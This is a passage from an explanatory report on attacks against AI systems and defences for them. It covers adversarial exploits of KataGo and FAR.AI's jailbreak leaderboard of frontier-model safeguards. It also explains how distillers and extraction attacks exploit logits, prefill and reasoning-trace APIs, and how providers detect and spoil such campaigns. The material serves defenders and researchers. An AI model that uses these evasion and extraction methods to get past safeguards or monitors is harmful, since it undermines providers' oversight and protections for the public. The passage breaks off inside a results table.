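| KataGo December 2023, more of the same training | Ring | 65% | 4,096 |
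| The same December 2023 network | "Gift" | 91% | 512 |
| KataGo May 2024, also trained on the two attacks above | Ring | 56% | 65,536 |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring | 42% | 65,536 |
| The same nine-round version, a different attacker | Ring | 81% | 512 |
| A new program with a different type of network | Ring | 78% | 65,536 |

The win rates don't measure steady progress or decline, because the researchers trained a new attacker each time and the amount of search varied. *Beyond the Board*, FAR.AI's article about the experiments, reports that the ring attack's win rate against the December 2023 network fell from 65% to 27% when KataGo used 65,536 visits.

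The "gift" attack exploits a separate weakness. KataGo lets the attacker capture two stones and then needs to take one back, but a rule against repeating an earlier position forbids it. The network makes this mistake even though it receives information about which moves the rule forbids. More search helps more against this attack than against rings.

For the nine-round defence, the researchers alternately trained an attacker to beat KataGo and KataGo to beat that attacker. The final version lost only a few percent of games to the earlier attackers. But at 512 visits, it lost 81% of games to a new attacker that had never played the intermediate versions and was trained with less than 5% as much computation as the final version. This attacker won only 4% of games at 4,096 visits, so the defence did make KataGo harder to beat. The defence also required a lot of computation, because finding new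 attacks took 18 times as much as training KataGo to resist them.

The program with a different network, a vision transformer, was a test of part of Wu's explanation. This type of network can relate distant parts of the board directly, so it should depend less on passing totals between neighbours. The program still lost 78% of games to a retrained attacker, so convolutional networks can't be the whole explanation. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play, in which a program trains only against opponents that play as it does. This fits Wu's point that rings are rare.

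Later in 2024, *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* reported that a network combining both types cut the ring attack's average success from 70.44% to 23.91%. But the ring attack was already known, and earlier defences had also done well against known attacks. The paper leaves other attacking strategies to future work. KataGo's training site lists a new strongest network from March 2026. Nobody appears to have published a test in which a new attacker trained against it, so it's unclear whether the weakness remains.

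In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world's strongest professional, became the first player to beat KataGo in an official game, according to a Korean newspaper report by 천 (2026), *'인류 대표' 신진서, 2점으로 AI 뛰어넘었다…혈투 끝에 4집반승*. He started with a two-stone advantage. The researcher who knew about rings had beaten an earlier version after giving it a nine-stone advantage. The comparison is inexact because the versions differed, but knowing the shortcut helped far more against the earlier version than being the world's best player.

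### How a defence comes to look sound

Owners can easily mistake a fake defence for a real one if they test it only against fixed attacks. Tseng and colleagues found that it was easy to protect KataGo against any particular attack, which is why such tests are misleading. An owner who trains a model to resist a collection of known attacks and then tests it on the same collection will get an excellent result, but an adaptive attacker will respond to the defence by trying attacks outside that collection.

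Researchers had made this mistake with image classifiers some years earlier. An attacker can fool a classifier by making tiny changes to an image's pixels, and usually finds those changes by following the gradient, which measures how the classifier's output would respond to a change in each pixel. Some defences made the gradient useless, for example by adding random noise inside the network. The usual attacks could then no longer find changes that would fool the classifier, but such changes still existed. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences from a leading machine-learning conference, found that seven relied on this effect, and developed attacks that got round it.

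Other researchers began to check new defences for five typical signs of a hidden gradient. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) warned in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that a defence can hide its gradient without showing these signs, so a fake defence could pass the checklist.

A safeguard can also be fake because it relies on a shortcut, reacting to the wording of a request rather than its meaning. A filter might block a famous attack copied from the internet but miss the same request in other words. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) observe in *AI Security Leaderboard* that AI companies patch widely shared attacks, but new wording often still exploits the underlying weakness.

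Combinations of safeguards have the same problem. FAR.AI, the research nonprofit behind much of the Go work, reports on its *model evaluation* page that a tailored attack succeeded 71% of the time against layered filters that had stopped every conventional attack. Developers can improve on this by training models against attackers that keep learning. In OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026), models trained this way became more robust than models trained against attackers that did not learn.

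### FAR.AI's comparison of safeguards

For FAR.AI, Timm and colleagues ran the same attacks on models from four developers in June and July 2026. The harmful requests covered five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber threats. They counted an attack as "universal" if it worked on more than 75% of the requests in at least one domain. They tried 1,000 random combinations of known techniques and 500 chosen by an expert.

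| Model | Universal attacks among 1,000 random ones | Among 500 chosen by an expert | Estimated cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000, if one exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000, if one exists |

The developers differ enough to matter to anyone who can choose which model to misuse. The expert's attacks mostly worked better where random ones already worked, so undirected testing gave a good idea of where the safeguards were weak. FAR.AI says in its announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), that every weakness it found belongs to a known class of attack for which defences already exist.

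The safeguards also varied between domains, and the developer could evidently strengthen them in one without fixing them in the others. The expert found ten universal attacks in biology on Grok 4.3 and none on Grok 4.5, but in the other four domains the newer model was about as vulnerable as the old one, or more so.

The zeros for Claude and GPT are harder to interpret. If a fraction p of all the possible combinations worked, the chance that 1,000 random ones would all fail is

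(1 − p)^1000

This is still about 5% when p is 0.3%. The full set contains over 100 million valid combinations, so the random test alone can't rule out that about 300,000 of them work. The expert's 500 attacks also failed, which makes such a large number less likely. But FAR.AI calls the leaderboard "a floor, not a clean bill of health". The researchers left out adaptive attacks, partly because of their cost, and attacks of that kind exposed weaknesses in the defended versions of KataGo.

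In a sample that people also checked, the automatic scoring missed 23.6% of the successful attacks and wrongly counted 2.3% of the unsuccessful ones as successes. The figures for Grok and Gemini are therefore probably somewhat low.

The Cognitive Revolution's podcast episode *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?* reports that Adam Gleave, a co-founder of FAR.AI and an author of both Go studies, has become more optimistic about defending language models. After a decade of mostly believing the problem unsolvable, he now thinks defenders can win in one important case, when someone wants detailed harmful help over a long conversation. To give such help, a model has to understand the request and keep cooperating for thousands of tokens, so a separate monitor has many chances to notice, whereas a Go program can lose a game through a single blunder. The episode still estimates that a determined expert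 can get past OpenAI's or Anthropic's safeguards within weeks.

### Searching for weaknesses on a copy

An adversary can look for weaknesses on a copy of the target or a similar model, where the provider can't see the attempts, as the Chinese military researchers did when they attacked a stand-in model. How well this works depends on whether the weaknesses transfer, meaning that they also affect the target.

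In Go, the idea behind the attack transferred to other programs much better than the attacker's style of play did. The attacker that had trained against KataGo won only 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs. Even that is remarkable for a player that loses to amateurs and that planned every move as if its opponent were KataGo. People who used the ring themselves beat both programs, as well as FineArt, whose code Tencent has not published. Wu also fed ring positions to Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and MiniGo, and found that all three misjudged them badly. An adversary who takes only a list of successful inputs from a copy may therefore have little success with them, and would have a much better chance after working out the shortcut.

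*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) found a similar problem in language models that act as judges. The researchers trained a model to write answers that one judge would accept, without giving the judge the correct answers. The judge began to accept more wrong answers, and so did judges from two other model families that were not used in the training. After one round of training, the judges from all three families accepted 255 answers that at least one of them had rejected before, including 117 that all three had rejected. The mistakes were in the arithmetic, not the format, so the judges seem to share a weakness in checking the reasoning.

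Attacks on safeguards may transfer less predictably. The Cognitive Revolution reports that attacks developed on open models, where the attacker can see the parameters, now work less well on commercial ones because developers' training methods have become more different. The judges only had to evaluate answers, while a commercial model's safeguards reflect its developer's own rules, training and filters.

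A student model trained on the target's answers may be a poor stand-in for studying the target's safeguards, because it can have similar abilities and still respond quite differently. If the student has seen few refusals, it gives little information about what the target will refuse. It also lacks the provider's separate classifiers. An adversary who wants to study safeguards on a copy has to collect examples of them at work, and the requests that produce those examples are more likely to attract attention.

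### Whether to keep safeguards secret

When developers hide how their safeguards work, adversaries have to experiment, which takes time and produces suspicious traffic. Anthropic, for example, noticed the laboratory that was trying out ways to extract Claude's reasoning. FAR.AI described the kinds of attack it used, but held some attacks back and shared unredacted transcripts only with the affected developers. This secrecy gives developers time to fix a weakness before many people can exploit it.

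Security specialists have long distrusted protection that depends on secrecy. Auguste Kerckhoffs, a Dutch cryptographer, argued in 1883 that a cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows how it works, as long as the key remains secret. The owner can quickly replace a stolen key, but a model's shortcuts are much harder to replace because they come from its training, and the developer may not know about them. The ring weakness went unexploited for three years, even though KataGo's code was public, because nobody had looked in the right way. Disclosure then helped the defence, because Wang and colleagues gave Wu game records to use in KataGo's training, but it also taught people around the world how to beat Go programs.

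How long secrecy delays an adversary depends on how fast the adversary can experiment. Suppose finding a hidden weakness takes 10,000 attempts. One account sending 26 requests a day, the average in the campaign that Anthropic reported in June 2026, would need more than a year. The whole campaign, at about 640,000 requests a day, could make 10,000 attempts in 23 minutes. Attempts to break safeguards are more conspicuous than coding questions, so a provider would probably ban many of the accounts before they finished. Even so, the laboratory that Anthropic noticed had found some techniques that worked.

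Developers therefore have good reason to keep a safeguard's details private, particularly those they can change quickly, such as how suspicious a request must look before a classifier blocks it. But they shouldn't count that secrecy as part of the safeguard's strength when they test it. Tseng and colleagues let each new attacker query the defended program and train against it, and all three defences failed. If they had tested only with the original attacker, they would have reported that KataGo's training on rings had solved the problem.

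## Limiting access, limiting what answers show, and detecting extraction

A provider can act against extraction before an outsider has any answers to train on. It can restrict who sends queries, leave the most revealing parts out of its answers, and look for extraction campaigns in the queries it receives. These measures also burden honest customers, who have to prove who they are, lose features they relied on, or risk a ban for looking suspicious.

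### Deciding who may send queries

Most providers ask for an email address and a means of payment before they open an account, and they may ask for more when a customer wants a discount or special permissions. In February 2026 Anthropic tightened its checks on accounts for education, security research programmes and start-ups, because people setting up fraudulent accounts exploited those routes most often. Programmes for vetted users attract impostors because they offer something ordinary customers don't get, so a distiller who can pass for a security researcher may get more from the account than one who signs up as a small business.

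Regional bans exclude customers by location or ownership. Anthropic's ban on China also covers foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies. A provider can look for banned customers by checking network addresses and payment details, but these checks are much less useful against disguises like those Anthropic attributed to Alibaba.

Usage limits cap how much one account can collect. A distiller who wants a million answers in 30 days needs 334 accounts if the provider allows each account 100 queries a day. A limit of 20 a day would raise that to 1,667 accounts, but a programmer working with an AI assistant could reach that limit in a morning. A limit of 100 would hardly have affected the campaign that Anthropic reported in June 2026, which made about 26 queries a day per account.

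Proxy services weaken all of these controls because the provider checks the account holder, but someone else writes the queries. Stricter identity checks make accounts more expensive to open, but a proxy can pay real people to open them with genuine documents. According to SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026), proxies sell access at a fraction of the official price, so a distiller may pay less per query than an honest customer. The NSA, CISA and FBI add that some resellers automatically disguise the user information that normally accompanies a request, leaving the provider less evidence for linking accounts.

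### What token probabilities give away

Since some distillers will get accounts anyway, providers also limit what each answer reveals. They first restricted token probabilities, which can expose parts of the model. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) used these probabilities to recover an entire layer from each of two OpenAI models.

To choose the next token, a language model first condenses the text so far into a list of h numbers. Its final layer multiplies this list by a table of parameters, W, to produce a score for every token in the vocabulary:

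scores = W × list

A standard formula turns the scores into probabilities. The vocabulary is much longer than the list. One of Meta's early Llama models, for example, had a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and a list of 4,096 numbers.

Suppose h is 2 and the vocabulary has four tokens. Two queries return the scores (1, 0, 1, 2) and (0, 1, 2, −1). Another returns (3, 2, 7, 4), which is three times the first set of scores plus twice the second. Every later reply will also be a weighted sum of the first two, because W has only two columns. An outsider who notices this learns that h is 2. The first two replies also determine W, except for a change of coordinates that can't be determined from the scores. If the service had returned only the most likely token each time, the outsider would have seen the fourth token once and then the third twice, and learned almost nothing about h or W.

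The same reasoning works for a real model, although it takes thousands of replies. With OpenAI's permission, the researchers tried the attack on five of its models and found the correct h for all five. In two older models, h was 1,024 (ada) and 2,048 (babbage), and the researchers extracted all of W for less than $20. They estimated that extracting it from a version of GPT-3.5 would cost about $2,000.

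OpenAI's and Google's APIs returned probabilities for only the few most likely tokens, but they also let callers make chosen tokens more or less likely. The researchers combined these two features to work out the missing probabilities. The attack was about ten times cheaper when both features were available. After the researchers warned them, both companies changed their APIs to block the attack or make it more expensive.

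The stolen layer is a small part of a large model. Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to extract the other layers, and no immediate practical use for the one they had. Their result matters more as evidence that two harmless-looking options can together reveal something the provider meant to keep secret. Even a short list of scores may reveal more than the caller asked about. In *What do your logits know?* (2026), researchers used just the 20 highest scores to predict properties that the query had not mentioned, with better-than-chance accuracy.

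Removing these features also takes them away from customers who had good uses for them, such as adjusting token probabilities to keep a model's output within certain limits. *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (2024), which independently reported the same weakness, argues that providers did not need to change their practice. Customers can use the scores as a signature of the model to detect unannounced changes, and the paper argues that such uses outweigh the harm to providers. That was a reasonable view of a leak that exposed one layer, but it is harder to defend now that large distillation campaigns are common, because full probabilities also make better training data than text alone.

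### Prefill and reasoning traces

Some APIs offer response prefill, which lets callers write the opening words of the model's answer. Anthropic's *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control* recommended it for skipping introductory remarks, keeping a character consistent in role-play, and making Claude answer in a fixed format that other software can read. In an experiment by Libon and colleagues, prefill also removed most of a published defence's protection. They note that Anthropic dropped prefill from Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 onwards, while DeepSeek still offers it. Whatever Anthropic's reason was, the change took that option away from distillers. Customers seem to lose little, because Anthropic has other ways to enforce a format.

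The loss of reasoning traces is more serious. Anthropic launched Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 with a mode, described in *Claude's extended thinking* (2025), in which the model spends longer on hard problems. The API returned all of the resulting reasoning. With the Claude 4 models, Anthropic began returning summaries instead, and in its documentation from that time it told customers who needed the full reasoning to contact the sales team. Callers still pay for every token of the hidden reasoning.

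Anthropic sends callers the full reasoning in encrypted form. The caller's software returns this encrypted block with the next message so the model can use its earlier reasoning. Distillers found a way to exploit this by altering earlier parts of the conversation. In response, according to Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, the API now checks that everything before a block is the same as when the model produced it. If something has changed, the API returns an error, or removes the block if the caller has chosen that setting.

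Anthropic first applied the rule to accounts created on or after 31 August 2026, because it saw the most distillation-related abuse among new accounts. This spared established customers some disruption but made older accounts more valuable to distillers. Anthropic applies the rule to every account for its newest models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2.

On several models, Anthropic also ties each block to the account that created it. A distiller whose account is banned can't simply continue its saved conversations from a new one, although it keeps any text it has collected. According to Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5*, that model also can't read blocks produced by the more powerful Fable and Mythos models. Without this restriction, a distiller could take reasoning from a well-protected model to one with weaker safeguards and try to extract it there.

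These rules also affect honest developers. Many programs replace the older messages in a long conversation with a summary, or change the model's list of available tools partway through a task. Both edits now break the match. Anthropic provides other ways to do both, but developers have to rewrite their software to use them. If they let the API remove the blocks instead, the model continues without its earlier reasoning and can use many more tokens.

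### What outside researchers lose

A raw reasoning trace can show how a model reached its answer. For example, the trace behind a correct solution to a maths problem might show that the model recognised the problem, recalled the answer and then constructed a derivation to fit. A summary could present only the derivation. Anthropic says that its summaries preserve the key ideas of the reasoning, but a different model writes them, and outside researchers can't check them against the original. Anyone studying whether Claude's stated reasoning matches its behaviour therefore can't separate Claude's effect on the text from the summarising model's.

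Researchers can still read the full traces of models such as DeepSeek's, but findings from those models may not apply to Claude or GPT because each developer trains its models differently.

This drawback might be acceptable if summaries stopped distillation, but the student models in Allouah and colleagues' experiment learned from them anyway. A plausible reconstruction of the reasoning can be good enough for distillation, but it doesn't help researchers who want to know what the original model actually did.

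A provider could give raw traces only to vetted researchers. Carlini and colleagues' experiment shows the benefits and drawbacks of such arrangements. They could confirm their results because OpenAI cooperated, but they chose their five models because those were the only ones they had permission to attack. They also agreed to OpenAI's request not to publish the size of the GPT-3.5 models. OpenAI had a good security reason for that request. Still, a provider that grants access can influence which models researchers study and what they publish, and an independent critic of the company may find it harder to get permission.

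### Keeping abilities in reserve

Armed forces go further than restricting access by leaving some settings of their radars, radios and jammers unused in peacetime. The US military calls these settings wartime reserve modes. The American ferret aircraft, for example, could learn nothing about a radar setting that Soviet crews had never switched on. But a reserve mode loses much of its value after its first use, because the enemy can then record it.

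An AI developer could likewise keep its strongest model, or some of that model's skills, for its own use, so that outsiders would have no answers to distil. But AI companies pay for their models by answering customers' questions, whereas a radar doesn't earn money in peacetime. Customers would also be unable to use whatever was withheld, and outside researchers could not examine it.

Holding a safeguard in reserve would cost less revenue. A developer could, for example, prepare an extra classifier and switch it on when a campaign began. The classifier would not protect the public until then. It also might not face a determined attacker until the developer needed it most. Before that, the developer would have to rely on its own tests, and KataGo's defences had also looked sound at first. Like secrecy, this approach makes most sense for details that a developer can change quickly.

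### Detectors that watch the queries

A provider that can't exclude every distiller has to find the rest among its customers. Early detectors looked for signs that a program had generated the queries. Attackers targeting image classifiers often had only a few real pictures, so they altered those to make more. One common method changed every pixel by a tenth of its full range, which put each new picture at a fixed distance from the original.

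In *PRADA* (2018), Juuti, Szyller and colleagues proposed measuring the distances between each client's successive queries. They found that these distances roughly follow a bell curve in ordinary use. A long run of altered pictures distorts the curve, which triggers an alarm. PRADA caught all the extraction attacks known at the time, with no false alarms. But *D-ADD* (2025) shows that PRADA does not detect attackers who send real photographs from an unrelated collection, because the distances between real photographs look normal.

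SEAT (similarity encoder by adversarial training), a detector from 2021, detects queries that resemble one another too closely. Its encoder is a network that turns each query into a list of numbers and is trained to give similar lists to a picture and its altered copies. *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (2025) explains that the method relies on extraction queries having a different pattern of similarities from those of honest users.

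Neither method works well on text without changes. *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* tested both in their original form on language queries. PRADA flagged 49.0% of attackers and 51.6% of honest users, while SEAT flagged 15.0% of attackers and 14.3% of honest users, so alarms from either method did little to identify attackers.

The researchers' own detector compares the provider's recent traffic with a collection of ordinary queries from the past. An encoder first places each query in a space where queries with similar meanings lie close together. A function k then gives every pair of queries a similarity score, which is close to 1 for near neighbours and close to 0 for distant ones. The detector calculates

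D = (average k within the ordinary queries) + (average k within the new queries) − 2 × (average k between the two groups)

If the new queries are ordinary too, all three averages are about the same, for example 0.3, and D is 0.3 + 0.3 − 0.6 = 0. If the new queries instead all come from a distiller interested in one subject, their average similarity to one another might be higher, at 0.5, and their average similarity to ordinary queries lower, at 0.25. D is then 0.3 + 0.5 − 0.5 = 0.3, even if no individual query looks odd.

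To set the alarm threshold, the researchers compared many pairs of ordinary batches and chose the value of D that 95% of the pairs stayed below, which required no examples of attacks. The table gives the results for groups of 1,500 queries. The SEAT and PRADA results come from versions that the researchers adapted to text.

| Attacker's share of the queries | Distribution test: groups flagged | Adapted SEAT | Adapted PRADA |
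|---|---|---|---|
| None (false alarms) | 0.3% | 13.6% | 7.3% |
| 5% | 59.0% | 31.7% | 18.9% |
| 10% | 93.7% | 64.5% | 25.4% |
| 25% | 100% | 93.2% | 58.2% |
| 100% | 100% | 100% | 77.8% |

The test has trouble with small shares because D shrinks with the square of the attacker's share. If the attacker sends 5% of the queries, D is on average 0.05², or one four-hundredth, of its value when the attacker sends all of them. Chance differences between batches can easily hide a signal that small, but larger batches reduce those differences. In tests on five of the study's fourteen combinations of attacker and ordinary traffic, the detector caught 1.2% of groups with a 5% attacker share when it examined 100 queries at a time, and 74.4% when it examined 1,500.

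The detector also needs clean examples of ordinary traffic. When the researchers replaced 5% of these examples with attackers' queries, false alarms rose to 62.7%. A provider that collects its examples from last month's traffic could therefore end up with an unreliable detector if a large extraction campaign was already running that month.

An attacker can try to choose queries that look ordinary. In one experiment on film reviews, this reduced detection from 84% to 70% when the attacker sent 5% of the queries, but made no difference when the attacker sent 10% or more. It also lowered the student model's accuracy from 76.4% to 67.4%. This loss may be avoidable, since Liu and colleagues later found that the test caught none of the batches a distiller had drawn from an existing pool of natural-looking questions.

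Most of the ordinary traffic in the June study came from narrow tasks such as classifying news stories or answering questions about a passage. A general chatbot receives questions about almost everything, so an extraction campaign would probably stand out less. Even if the false-alarm rate stayed at 0.3%, a service with 150 million queries a day would check 100,000 groups of 1,500 and get about 300 false alarms.

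### Judging accounts instead of queries

Providers can look for signs of extraction in account data as well as in the text of queries. The three US agencies recommend comparing each account's usage with its subscription. Providers set a flat monthly fee on the assumption that one person will use the account, and not around the clock. If a personal subscription runs at full capacity day and night, several people or a program are probably using it. The agencies also advise providers to look for personal accounts with as much traffic as a large business. According to SecureWorld, other warning signs include similar registration details on many accounts and frequent switching between models.

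These signs have innocent explanations. A new customer may reach maximum usage on the first day because it moved a finished product from another provider. A small company may share one subscription to save money, which can break the provider's rules without being distillation. Attackers can also avoid suspicious ratios by spreading their queries over more accounts. SecureWorld reports that StepFun balanced its traffic across a pool of employees' accounts.

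### Why most flagged accounts can be innocent

Even an accurate detector produces mostly false alarms when the accounts it is meant to catch are rare. Suppose a service has 10 million accounts, of which 1,000 belong to a distillation campaign, and its detector flags 90% of the campaign's accounts and 0.1% of the others. It would flag 900 of the campaign's accounts and about 10,000 others.

| | Accounts | Flagged |
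|---|---|---|
| In the campaign | 1,000 | 900 |
| Everyone else | 9,999,000 | 9,999 |
| Total | 10,000,000 | 10,899 |

Only 900 of the 10,899 flagged accounts, or about 8%, belong to the campaign. If the provider banned every flagged account, it would ban about eleven innocent customers for every distiller.

Flagging all 1,000 of the campaign's accounts would raise the campaign's share of flagged accounts only to 9%. Cutting the false alarm rate to 0.01% would raise that share to 47%, even with detection still at 90%. A more sensitive detector can therefore be a poor choice if it also raises more false alarms. Another method in the June study caught 70.5% of the groups with a 5% attacker share, more than the distribution test did, but it also flagged 14.2% of ordinary groups.

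Linking accounts can improve these odds greatly. Suppose the provider uses payment cards, network addresses and the timing of requests to sort its accounts into groups of 50, and the campaign's accounts fill 20 of these groups. The detector flags about 45 accounts in each campaign group and an average of 0.05 in each innocent group. If false alarms are independent, an innocent group has about a two-in-a-billion chance of having five or more flagged accounts. A rule that acts only on groups with at least five flagged accounts would find the whole campaign and almost certainly leave every innocent group alone.

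In practice, false alarms are correlated. Fifty employees of the same company may share a payment card, an office network and a project, so whatever makes one of them look suspicious is likely to make the others look suspicious too. Khilar's monitors had this problem with honest groups running a maths benchmark. Linking can also fail if a campaign gives each account its own card and address. Linking accounts therefore helps a provider choose which ones to investigate, but someone still has to find out what they are being used for.

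Detecting extraction across accounts also requires the provider to store and compare information about all its users. Carlini and colleagues raised this problem when they considered limiting how often anyone could repeat a certain kind of query. An attacker could evade the limit by using several accounts, so the provider would have to pool all its users' queries, at a significant risk to their privacy. The pool would include what people tell chatbots about their illnesses, finances and unreleased products.

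### Sharing evidence between companies

When a campaign uses several providers, each has only part of the evidence. Anthropic gives other AI developers, cloud companies and the authorities technical indicators, such as network addresses, that can help identify a campaign. In some of the cases it reported in February 2026, partners who had seen the same actors on their own platforms corroborated its findings.

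Indicators help because they raise the base rate. Suppose one company confirms a campaign and gives a second company the network addresses and payment details. The second company finds 5,000 matching accounts, 800 of which belong to the same campaign. If it runs the detector from the earlier example on those 5,000 accounts alone, it will flag 720 guilty accounts and about four innocent ones, so more than 99% of the flagged accounts are guilty. The detector is the same, but 16% of the accounts it searches are now guilty, instead of one in 10,000.

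The matching accounts would be harder to find if the campaign used different cards and addresses with each provider. Resellers that disguise user information leave fewer details to match. Indicators also go out of date as distillers replace their accounts.

The US agencies want model providers, cloud companies and resellers to compare their evidence, but SecureWorld points out that competing AI developers have no established way to do this. The agencies don't name anyone to organise the sharing or explain what legal protection the participants would have. Companies have reason to worry about sharing evidence, because an indicator may contain a customer's personal data, and a rival can learn from a list of suspicious accounts who a company's largest customers are and how much they use its models. Competition authorities might also object if the leading developers agreed among themselves which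 customers to refuse.

Sharing can also spread mistakes. If a company shared all 10,899 accounts from the base-rate example before investigating them, it would accuse 9,999 innocent customers. One provider's false alarm could then shut a customer out of every leading model, and that customer might never learn why. Companies can reduce this risk by sharing only confirmed cases and correcting any that prove wrong, although waiting for confirmation gives the campaign more time to collect answers.

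## Altered answers and decoys

A provider that suspects a distillation campaign can keep answering the accounts involved but change the answers so that they make poor training data. Banning the accounts alerts the distillers, who then replace them. If the provider spoils the answers instead, the distillers may go on paying for data that does their model little good. In their September 2026 advisory, the NSA, CISA and FBI recommend that American AI companies "subtly alter responses" to suspected distillers to make the campaigns less effective.

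Altering answers is difficult because customers and distillers want much the same thing from them, a correct solution with clear reasoning. Researchers have therefore looked for changes that make an answer less useful for training a student model without making it less useful to a human reader.

### Antidistillation sampling

Later studies have mostly tested antidistillation sampling, a method from Savani, Trockman and colleagues' *Antidistillation Sampling* (2025). As the teacher model generates an answer, several next tokens would often serve about equally well, and the method favours the ones that would most harm a student model trained on them.

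The provider doesn't know what model the distiller will train, so it uses a small model of its own, the proxy student, as a stand-in. It also needs a measure of how bad the proxy is at the skill it wants to protect. This measure is the loss, ℓ, which might be how poorly the proxy predicts correct solutions to a set of maths problems. For each candidate token, the harm is

Δ(token) = ℓ(proxy after one small training step on the token) − ℓ(proxy before that step)

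A positive Δ means that learning from the token would make the proxy worse. The teacher then picks its next token with a probability proportional to

exp(log p(token) / τ + λ × Δ(token))

Here p is the teacher's ordinary probability, τ is the temperature (which controls how randomly the teacher picks each token), and λ is the strength of the defence. When λ is 0, the teacher writes as usual.

Suppose that τ is 1 and that only three tokens are possible at some point in a solution.

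| Next token | Usual probability | Δ | Probability with λ = 1 | With λ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "so" | 60% | −1 | 28% | 7% |
| "then" | 30% | 0 | 38% | 27% |
| "fibre" | 10% | +1 | 34% | 66% |

At the lower strength, the teacher often replaces "so" with "then", which a reader would hardly notice. But it also writes "fibre" a third of the time at that strength, and usually at the higher one.

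Calculating Δ directly would take a training step and a full test of the proxy for every token in the vocabulary, each time the teacher wrote a word. Savani and colleagues found a much cheaper approximation. They save a second copy of the proxy, with its parameters shifted slightly in the direction that increases its loss. For small steps, Δ is then proportional to

(log q′(token) − log q(token)) / ε

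where q is the original proxy's probability for the token, q′ is the worse copy's, and ε is the size of the shift. If the worse copy finds a token more likely than the original does, training on that token pulls a student in the wrong direction. The provider only has to run the two copies once for each token the teacher writes.

In the experiments, the teacher was a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model from DeepSeek, the proxy a 3-billion-parameter model from Alibaba, and the student a model of similar size from Meta. The defence worked even though the proxy and the student came from different families. Savani and colleagues compared it with a cruder way of spoiling training data, raising the temperature until the teacher starts making mistakes. When they raised it enough to push the student below its accuracy before distillation, the teacher got only 20% of the problems right. Antidistillation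 sampling could lower the student's accuracy by the same amount while the teacher still got 70% right.

The published examples show what customers would have to read. At a strength that leaves the teacher with 82% accuracy, its solution to a problem about saving for a wallet reads normally until the words "beverage Stingy Betty" appear near the end. At 71% accuracy, a solution about a painter's sales opens with the word "fiber" repeated, followed by a refusal to help with sales calculations and then a correct calculation of the total. At 28%, much of the text is fragments of English and Chinese. All three solutions end with the correct answer, so they would get full marks on a test that checks only final answers. *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation* (2026) therefore argues that evaluations should also measure how fluent and usable the teacher's reasoning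 remains.

### Retraining the teacher or rewriting its reasoning

*DOGe* (Li, Tan and colleagues, 2025) builds the alteration into the teacher by retraining only its final layer, which scores the possible next tokens. The training aims to keep the answers correct while pushing the reasoning away from what proxy students would predict. This adds no time when the model answers a query, and a provider can store ordinary and defensive versions of the layer and switch between them.

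With DeepSeek's model as the teacher, a small student model from Google scored 22.7 points lower than the original student on school maths and 39 points lower on commonsense questions, even though the defensive training had used only maths problems. The teacher's scores changed by no more than 2.4 points on any test, and rose slightly on maths. But the strength of the defence needs careful tuning, because when Li and colleagues increased it about threefold, the teacher's accuracy fell to nearly zero along with the student's.

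The retrained teacher's reasoning is typically coherent but full of expressions of doubt and unnecessary checks. Li and colleagues also show what they call a rare failure, in which the teacher mixed languages and wrote meaningless steps before giving the right answer.

A provider can also leave the teacher unchanged and have a second model edit its reasoning traces. Ma, Yeoh and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting*. They told the second model to make each trace less useful for training while keeping its meaning and final answer. In the best version, a third model repeatedly reworded that instruction, and the researchers kept the wordings that harmed proxy students most. Students trained on the resulting traces scored below 20% on both school and competition maths. The largest reduction was 61.3% compared with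 training on the unedited traces.

The teacher's accuracy rose by about 3% on school maths and 22% on competition maths because the rewriting model corrected some of the teacher's mistakes. Providers shouldn't count on this benefit, because the rewriting model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, is far larger than the 7-billion-parameter teacher. A company defending its best model has no better one to correct it. Passing every answer through a second model would also add expense and delay.

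Ma and colleagues tested two ways a distiller might respond, paraphrasing the traces and giving more weight to their key steps. Both made the student even worse. However, they acknowledge that they tested only students trained by imitation.

### Results against more realistic distillers

Savani and colleagues' original evaluation assumed a distiller who sends each prompt once and trains on the answer it receives. Libon and colleagues repeated the evaluation with the same three models and 5,231 school maths problems, but varied what the distiller could do. They focused on five strengths of the defence at which the teacher still solved at least 70% of the problems. Under the original assumptions, these settings could cut the student's accuracy by about 40% while lowering the teacher's by 20%.

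That result depended on the distiller training on the answers unaltered. When the distiller first did some simple tidying of the answers on its own computer, the student became better than it was before distillation at all five strengths of the defence. A query budget of twice the number of prompts almost cancelled the defence at the three weakest strengths. When the distiller could also use response prefill, larger budgets almost cancelled it at all five.

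A larger query budget is a fair assumption because the defence also gives honest customers a reason to send more queries. If the weakened teacher solves a problem half the time, a customer who needs the right answer must ask twice on average. Libon and colleagues argue that a test should allow the distiller at least as many queries as such a customer would need. This budget grows as the defence gets stronger, and with it the student recovered almost completely at the higher defence strengths.

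Allouah and colleagues changed only how the student learns. Their adaptive student gives more weight in training to the answers that help it most, and sends no extra queries. They also propose a cheaper defence called product of experts, in which the teacher picks tokens with a probability proportional to

p(token)^(1−γ) × q(token)^γ

where q is again the proxy student's probability and γ, between 0 and 1, sets the strength. This makes a token less likely if the teacher favours it much more than the proxy does, since such tokens are likely to carry skill that the student lacks. The table gives their results on school maths.

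| Defence | Teacher's accuracy | Passive student | Adaptive student | Time to write answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87% | 57% | 57% | 1× |
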